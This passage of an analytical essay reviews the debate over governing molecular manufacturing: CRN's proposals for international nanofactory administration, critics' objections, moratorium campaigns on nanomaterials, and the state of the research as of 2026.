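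The sociologist James Hughes also rejected a ban in favour of global regulation, but his account of arms control shows how difficult such regulation is. Hughes (2007) reports in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that neither the United States nor Russia would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections of nuclear facilities in their treaties of the early 1990s. The United States and the Soviet Union had also refused to give international agencies unrestricted access to laboratories that could do biodefence work. Hughes saw slight progress in bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear power and investigates suspected weapons work.

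That agency is probably CRN's best precedent, because it allows countries to use a technology while inspectors look for misuse. But it has no power to force a government to cooperate, and Hughes thought the United Nations had failed to put enough pressure on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. He believed that regulating emerging technologies would require compelling sanctions against states that broke the rules.

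A contributor to the Foresight Institute's website expected economics to help restrict nanofactories. Specialized machinery is cheaper and faster than general-purpose machinery, so billion-dollar plants would build the home nanofactories. The home machines would be as common as laser printers and could make almost anything except the programmable equipment needed for another nanofactory. Inspectors could then concentrate on a limited number of large plants. This is plausible for ordinary consumers, but someone who wanted an unrestricted factory to make weapons would not care whether it was the cheapest design.

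### Three kinds of organization

Phoenix had been thinking about who should run such a system since before he founded CRN. In *Administering Nanotechnology*, an early essay for the Foresight Institute's Nanodot, he proposed a three-branch "interlateral organization" that he had worked out with Robert Chappell. Each branch would represent a different way of thinking about how organizations should behave.

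Phoenix developed the theory behind this in *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications* (November 2002). He started from Jane Jacobs's book *Systems of Survival*, which describes one code of conduct for governments and another for commerce, and added a third for people who create information and give it away. By "ethics" he meant the working rules of an institution, not a person's moral beliefs.

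| | Guardian | Commercial | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Police, armies | Companies | Open-source programmers |
| Main goal | Safety | Profit | Freedom |
| Who gains | One side gains what the other loses | Both sides gain from a trade | Everyone can have a copy |
| Typical rules | Be loyal, rely on force, shun trading | Be honest, compete, shun force | Publish everything, collaborate, shun force |
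| Planning horizon | Decades | Years | Months |

Phoenix thought that mixing these codes produced what Jacobs called "monstrous moral hybrids". Jacobs gave the example of a police department that paid officers bonuses for making arrests. Bonuses are a normal commercial incentive, but these led the officers to make many false arrests.

Nanofactories would need all three codes because somebody would have to police dangerous uses, somebody would have to pay for much of the development, and people could copy designs at almost no cost. Each branch of the interlateral organization would work out its own policy, and the branches would then negotiate a compromise. Scientists and moralists would advise them but not make policy. The organization would watch for independent development, inspect military programmes, certify products and designers, and settle disputes such as whether to release designs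 for making psychoactive drugs.

The Guardian branch would have to include all the major industrial nations. The Commercial branch, or a parallel organization, would need actual control over how the technology spread. Phoenix thought this would require "an unusual degree of humility and pragmatism" and ended by asking readers whether it could work.

By December 2002 Phoenix was more doubtful about putting everything in one organization. In *Ethical Administration*, he wrote that even separate branches of the same body would be difficult to maintain, and that complex problems required several organizations with clear lines of responsibility.

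The following October CRN called publicly for a new international system. According to CRN's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), Treder had presented the proposal at a conference in Darmstadt, Germany. CRN believed no existing body could manage all the benefits and risks. Treder said the world did not need the new system yet, but creating it might take as long as twenty years and the technology could arrive sooner.

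Three years later, Treder (2006) still had the same worry. In *Global Geoethical Implementation of Nanofactory Production*, he said that international agreements had to be in place before anyone developed the technology, and feared that the institutions would take longer to build than the technology. But he argued that the sooner people developed it, the sooner they would understand and avert its dangers. Following both pieces of advice is hard because faster development leaves less time to build the institutions.

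The administration would itself be dangerous, because it would decide what everyone could manufacture, know where every nanofactory was, and be able to switch them off. Phoenix wrote that a nanotechnology police force would need broad powers to use force on "random people or property", and that it was crucial that the police be incorruptible. In his earlier Nanodot essay on regulation, he had warned that a central source distributing all technology would amount to a dictatorship. A system of restricted nanofactories comes uncomfortably close to that, although people could still invent and share their own designs.

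As a safeguard, Phoenix proposed that different kinds of organization keep each other in check. But only the Guardians could use force, since the other two codes forbid it. Control over deployment would give the Commercial side some leverage, but Phoenix did not explain who would prevail if the Guardians refused to compromise. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, he and Treder wrote that the technology might require some form of international regulation, but they also listed "worldwide oppressive governance" among its possible consequences.

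Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance*, recalled that people had mostly dismissed CRN's 2003 proposals as unachievable, ill-advised or both. He was cautiously optimistic because policy advisers were taking the risks of early nanotechnology more seriously and support was growing for international intervention when a government failed to protect its own people. Neither trend had much bearing on whether powerful states would let inspectors into their laboratories. Treder also said that an international administration might prove unnecessary.

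### Cascio's objections and Phoenix's change of mind

The futurist Jamais Cascio raised two objections with CRN in the 2006 interview for WorldChanging. He was a sympathetic critic and belonged to a task force CRN had set up to study the technology.

Cascio first compared the proposed controls to copy protection on films and software, which stops ordinary people from making a copy for a friend but does little to stop professional pirates. He expected controls on nanofactories to fail in the same way, driving the worst uses underground while preventing ordinary people from doing useful and mostly harmless things.

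CRN answered that it was too early to dismiss all regulation from above. It agreed that regulation would mean losing many opportunities, and that it would be difficult to restrict only the dangerous uses of such a general technology. But a nanofactory could be used for so many kinds of harm that CRN was not willing to give up on rules. CRN thus explained why controls would be desirable, but did not show that they would stop a determined pirate. The comparison with films may even understate the difficulty of CRN's plan, because a pirated film, unlike a nanofactory, cannot make more equipment for pirates.

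Cascio also objected that openness might be safer than control. He said that most experts considered open-source software more secure than proprietary software, and that open access to the genome of the SARS virus had helped researchers find a treatment. CRN replied that a completely closed system would probably prevent some dangers, such as grey goo built by hobbyists, if nobody in power was "insanely stupid". But it did not think anyone could count on that, and concluded that even a planet-wide dictatorship with everything locked down would not be safe.

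CRN then compared full openness with a world in which open-source development was illegal but people could still get bootleg nanofactories. It thought openness would probably not be much more dangerous and would certainly make defences easier to develop. This was a large concession, because the 2003 plan depended on nobody having a bootleg factory. CRN's own reasoning implied that once the controls had failed, it would be better to let many people work on the technology openly.

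Phoenix still had doubts about regulation in October 2008. The notes for his interview that month on the podcast The Future And You include the topic of why molecular manufacturing "may prove to be impossible to regulate". They do not give his reasons, and "may" implies that regulation could still work.

Phoenix had changed his mind about development by August 2014, when he spoke to GiveWell. He now thought that gradual public work by "makers", a loose community of hobbyists and academics, would be safer than a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. He thought the makers' work would have no military component, would give society time to adjust, and would be less likely to give one country a dangerous lead. GiveWell's notes describe this as "a reversal from his previous position" but do not specify exactly what that position was.

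Phoenix thought that makers, with a well-planned start, might be able to build objects about a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years. He did not expect them to produce a nanofactory soon, because it would take too many resources and too much coordination. He also wanted a group of experts to consider whether the technology was too dangerous to develop even this way.

His new view did not contradict all of the 2003 plan, which had not called for a secret military project. But a community of makers would consist of many independent groups, which is incompatible with "one and only one" programme. Phoenix also told GiveWell that outsiders might not notice a secret government project, because it would not need to recruit the top scientists whose silence would attract attention. If so, nobody could be sure that an official programme was the only one. Public research could in principle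 still produce the restricted nanofactory, but by then many people would know how to build one without the restrictions.

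## What has happened since, and how it bears on the dispute

Nobody has publicly built a nanofactory, and no government appears to have banned the research that might lead to one. Neither side's policy has therefore been properly tested, but the forecasts can now be compared with events.

### The forecasts

Phoenix wrote in *Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning*, an August 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists, that there was "very little doubt" that someone would develop molecular manufacturing within three decades. He added that it might take only ten years, because the technology would be immensely useful and was getting easier to develop. The ten years ended in 2013. His main forecast runs until 2033, so it has not failed yet, but progress would have to be much faster for it to come true.

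Phoenix also published *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, an 84-page paper in the Journal of Evolution and Technology. It described a complete factory built around "fabricators", the tiny machines that would do the chemistry. Treder wrote in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern* that Phoenix believed existing engineering could handle everything except the fabricator. Phoenix expected the first nanofactory to follow soon after the first fabricator. Treder added that each tabletop factory "could make ten thousand more pretty quickly". CRN worried that this might happen before governments had any way to control it.

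The fabricator was a very large exception, and nobody has built one. But two decades of slow progress do not refute Phoenix's claim that the final step would be short, because nobody has reached the point where that step begins. If he was right, there may still be little warning.

### Two outside assessments

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether manufacturers could use molecular self-assembly. In self-assembly, molecules jostle at random until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water does when it freezes. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the council's report, found that industry already made materials and simple devices this way. The council's committee also chose to examine the more ambitious systems Drexler had proposed.

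Simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so it works badly for complicated products. If each joint has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a product with a million joints has about a 37% chance of being perfect, and one with ten million has about a 0.005% chance. Complicated products need machinery that guides the parts or removes the bad ones.

The committee wrote that Drexler's machines, which would do the guiding, would have to make very few errors, work very fast and use energy with near-perfect efficiency to make large objects. Drexler had given technical arguments that engineers could eventually achieve this. The committee found the arguments hard to judge because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory, and it concluded that the performance of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's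 1903 study of space rockets, a flattering comparison, although the first satellite did not reach orbit until 54 years after that study.

The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory. A note on the Foresight Institute's website, titled *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* and signed "Christine", called the chapter "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC" and expressed hope that federal nanotechnology money would follow.

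GiveWell's June 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, reported that there was still no focused research effort. Open Philanthropy based its finding that experts did not agree on feasibility on this review. Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell that a decade might be enough to develop the technology, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty and the scientist Adam Marblestone all expected it to take longer. Phoenix's 2003 forecast did not include those conditions, which make it more reasonable but also much harder to prove wrong.

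The people GiveWell interviewed thought dangerous capabilities were extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless a government developed them in secret. This offers some reassurance about CRN's concern that the final step in development would be short, at least if the work is done openly.

### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

The most relevant recent experiments concern mechanochemistry, the basic operation of a fabricator. Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, used a modified scanning microscope with specially designed molecules as its tools. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), they described adding carbon atoms to a clean silicon crystal and removing silicon atoms from it at controlled positions.

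Kirby (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms in patterns and then added more carbon to build chains. Earlier experimenters had performed single operations of this kind but had not assembled extended structures with strong chemical bonds. In 2006, the National Research Council had found demonstrations of this sort missing.

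They are still a very long way from a factory. Phoenix and Treder's standard building block contained a billion atoms. An instrument that added a pair of carbon atoms every second, without stopping or making a mistake, would need almost 16 years to finish one block. In Drexler's designs, each device performs more than a million operations a second, and a factory would need enormous numbers of devices.

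Other groups are working on related ideas:

- **Proteins:** ARIA's *Universal Fabricators* is a £50 million programme run by a British government research agency. It pays 11 teams to use proteins to assemble materials for optical fibres, membranes and magnets.
- **Molecules:** Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have built an AI system that moves individual molecules to make custom materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).
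- **Micro-machines:** The company Atomic Machines has raised $250 million for a system that builds tiny machines directly from code, as reported by Popa (2026), in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*. These machines are on the scale of micrometres, a thousand times larger than nanometres.
- **Atomic layers and clusters:** The Nanjing University physicist Song Fengqi expects "atomic-level manufacturing" to become an industry within about ten years, according to Gao (2026), in *Experts discuss atomic-level manufacturing*, a China Science Daily report. Song means such things as chip processing and materials one atom thick.

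None of these projects is trying to build a machine that can copy itself. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, a sympathetic look back at Drexler's book, Ventura (2026) still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

### The moratorium calls after 2004

The campaign for a moratorium increasingly concentrated on nanomaterials in consumer products. In 2007 a broad coalition of environmental groups, trade unions and others agreed on precautionary principles for overseeing them. The following year Brent Blackwelder, president of Friends of the Earth, called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on nanoparticles in consumer products in *Comment on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*. He counted more than 600 such products already on sale. He thought a treaty might take too long, since the climate agreements had wasted a decade and a half, and wanted the United States to act first.

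The campaigners came closest to success in the European Parliament. According to ETC Group's *The Big Downturn?* (2010), 658 of 684 members voted in March 2009 for a moratorium on foods containing nanomaterials until regulators had suitable safety tests. National ministers refused the moratorium. Parliament repeated its demand in July 2010, and in November the European Commission rejected it but accepted mandatory labelling.

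Governments instead made rules for particular substances and uses. American regulators, for example, restricted two types of carbon nanotube, and California required nanotube manufacturers to hand over safety information. More than 60 governments had nanotechnology programmes by 2010, and together they had spent over $50 billion. The ETC Group itself concluded that governments had invested too much to retreat. This supports Howard's 2002 case for acting early, though it is little help in judging whether an early ban on molecular manufacturing would have lasted.

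In 2010 the ETC Group renewed its call for a moratorium on nanomaterials and for the withdrawal of nanomaterial products that people eat or put on their skin. In an undated summary of its position, the group also calls for a ban on "self-assembling nanomaterials" and on patents for nanoscale technologies. If the group meant machines that copy themselves, "self-assembling" is the wrong term. The National Research Council counted ordinary crystallization as self-assembly, so a literal ban would cover a good deal of existing industry. It might also miss a nanofactory, whose machinery would push molecules into place instead of letting them arrange themselves.

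### No international administration

Nobody has begun to build the institutions CRN wanted. Treder warned in 2003 that they might take twenty years to create, and that time has now passed.

Roco, the American official who had criticized the ETC Group's report, started an International Dialogue on responsible nanotechnology research that met in 2004, 2006 and 2008. Government officials attended as individuals and could not make binding decisions, and plans for a fourth meeting in Russia fell through. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set up one working party on the safety of nanomaterials and another on wider policy, but neither resembled an inspectorate for nanofactories.

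Even modest oversight of nanomaterials proved difficult. Britain asked companies to report voluntarily on the risks of their nanomaterials, and received eleven submissions in two years, two of them from universities. A similar American scheme had attracted 29 companies by about its halfway point. CRN never proposed to rely on voluntary reporting. But these companies were only making particles, and many refused to identify them, so persuading governments to open secret weapons laboratories would be much harder.

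Governments have had no nanofactories to administer, so the lack of an administration does not show that one is impossible. The idea of a restricted nanofactory has also persisted. Drexler suggested to GiveWell that designers could limit nanofactories to a range of products that excluded weapons.

### Why progress has been slow

Phoenix argued that nobody could prevent development. No government has tried, so it is still unknown whether a ban would have failed. He also expected the technology to arrive soon because it was useful and getting easier to develop, but it has not arrived. Technical difficulty, lack of money and professional stigma could each explain the delay, and each would affect the dispute differently.

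Jones told GiveWell that the main obstacle was the inherent difficulty of the science, though he accepted that ambitious, uncertain projects also had trouble getting grants. The history of atomic manipulation supports him. In 1989 IBM researchers took 22 hours to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, or about 38 minutes per atom. Scanning microscopy has been an active field of research ever since, but experimenters have only recently begun to build extended carbon structures with it. The enabling technologies did improve, as Phoenix and Kurzweil had predicted, but no one has a fabricator yet.

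If molecular manufacturing has not been built mainly because it is difficult, Joy's timetable was wrong and an early halt would have prevented very little. Stopping laboratory work, as the ETC Group demanded, would have sacrificed little for the same reason. Phoenix's case against a ban would also be weaker than he thought, because a difficult technology needs a large project, which inspectors could find more easily than a small one.

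Money was scarce. In 2014 Phoenix told GiveWell that the world was spending about $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing, assuming there were no secret projects. The US government's nanotechnology programme alone was to receive more than $1.5 billion in 2015. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years, or $15 million a year, would significantly expand the field of molecular manufacturing.

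If lack of money caused the delay, governments were able to slow the technology by not funding it, without a treaty or inspectors. That would have given Joy and the ETC Group some of what they wanted. But the delay would have lasted only as long as every capable government withheld funding, and Phoenix thought a secret state project might need as few as ten years, so his doubts about a permanent ban would stand.

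Phoenix emphasized stigma, saying that scientists working on molecular manufacturing began to face limits on their careers in the mid-1990s, partly because colleagues doubted that it was possible. He also said that leaders of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative and the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had opposed the work because they feared that talk of its dangers would lead politicians to cut funding for all nanotechnology. Their opposition cannot explain how the trouble started, because the Initiative did not begin until 2001. Phoenix was an advocate of the field describing its opponents, so his account needs support from other people.

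If he was right, scientists came close to the self-restraint Joy wanted, although many were protecting their budgets rather than humanity. Joy and the ETC Group may have helped cause this by publicizing the dangers. But the ETC Group wanted society to understand and assess the technology before work went ahead, and stigma discourages people from studying it at all. GiveWell heard that little of the academic work on the ethics and law of nanotechnology concerned molecular manufacturing. This resembles the harm Phoenix expected from a ban, in which responsible people stay away and nobody prepares for misuse. Stigma would also do little to stop a secret military programme.

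The three causes probably reinforced each other. Drexler told GiveWell that disagreement over feasibility was holding up progress, and scarce funding makes it harder to run the experiments that could settle it. Difficulty still looks like the most important cause. Dozens of governments were funding nanotechnology by 2010, and it would be surprising if American budget politics had deterred them all from an easy route to such a powerful technology.

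The best test of whether money or science is the main obstacle would be to fund the work. If a funder spent Jones's $150 million and researchers soon progressed from placing atoms to building machines that make parts, the main obstacle was probably a lack of money, but if they got stuck on errors and speed, it was the science. The CBN experiments suggest that a dedicated effort can achieve things that decades of general microscope research did not, though they are a small step.

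The British protein programme will offer some evidence too. Jayapurna, in *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis*, describes protein assembly as underfunded and outside what academic biologists or manufacturers normally consider. Researchers can design a single protein but cannot yet direct trillions of them to form a useful material. His provisional minimum targets include making more than a gram of solid material, or ten metres of fibre, in a month. If 11 well-funded teams fall far short of these targets, difficulty becomes a more convincing explanation, although assembling materials with proteins is a different problem from building a nanofactory.

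Stigma is harder to measure. Grant records could show whether reviewers rejected good proposals for their association with Drexler, and whether similar work did better under another name. China offers a rough comparison. Scientists there openly promote atomic-level manufacturing but are working on chips and thin materials, not nanofactories. This suggests that American stigma was not the main obstacle, but the evidence is weak because scepticism about Drexler's ideas extended beyond America. Britain's Royal Society had also dismissed molecular manufacturing, reporting that it had found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible.
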